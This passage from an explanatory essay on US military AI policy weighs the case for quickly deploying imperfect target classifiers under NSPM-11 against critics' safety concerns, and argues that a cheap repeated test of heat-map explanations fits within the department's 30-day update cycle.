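There is a serious argument for using a flawed classifier rather than none. If analysts sift photographs by hand while an enemy's software finds targets in minutes, the delay can cost lives. Fast updates can also make systems safer. Hegseth wanted feedback from operators within days, so an analyst who reported a missed desert tank might soon have a better classifier. But this only works for faults that people notice, and a convincing heat map makes some faults harder to notice.

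Critics doubted that the department would take enough care. Senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was long enough to analyze how changes to the weapons directive might affect the risk to US troops, and asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. Defense One noted that the January strategy never mentions the ethical use of AI.

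Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who assessed NSPM-11 alongside Nguyen, saw more continuity than change in the memorandum. He approved of its emphasis on human accountability and thought updating the weapons directive made sense, but questioned whether people would trust this White House to carry the policy out. Nguyen read the memorandum as requiring both speed and safeguards. The Pentagon had taken a similar view in its 2022 plan, arguing that Responsible AI speeds adoption by overcoming users' hesitation. That is a good reason to make AI trustworthy, but a rushed team could also overcome hesitation with explanations that only look good.

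The need for speed is a better argument against slow committees than against a test of heat maps. The test on 200 photographs needs three runs of the classifier per photograph, or 600 in all, which is a small computing job. Choosing the photographs, the filler and the pass mark takes longer, but a project has to do most of that only once. It could then repeat the test on each new model within Hegseth's 30 days.
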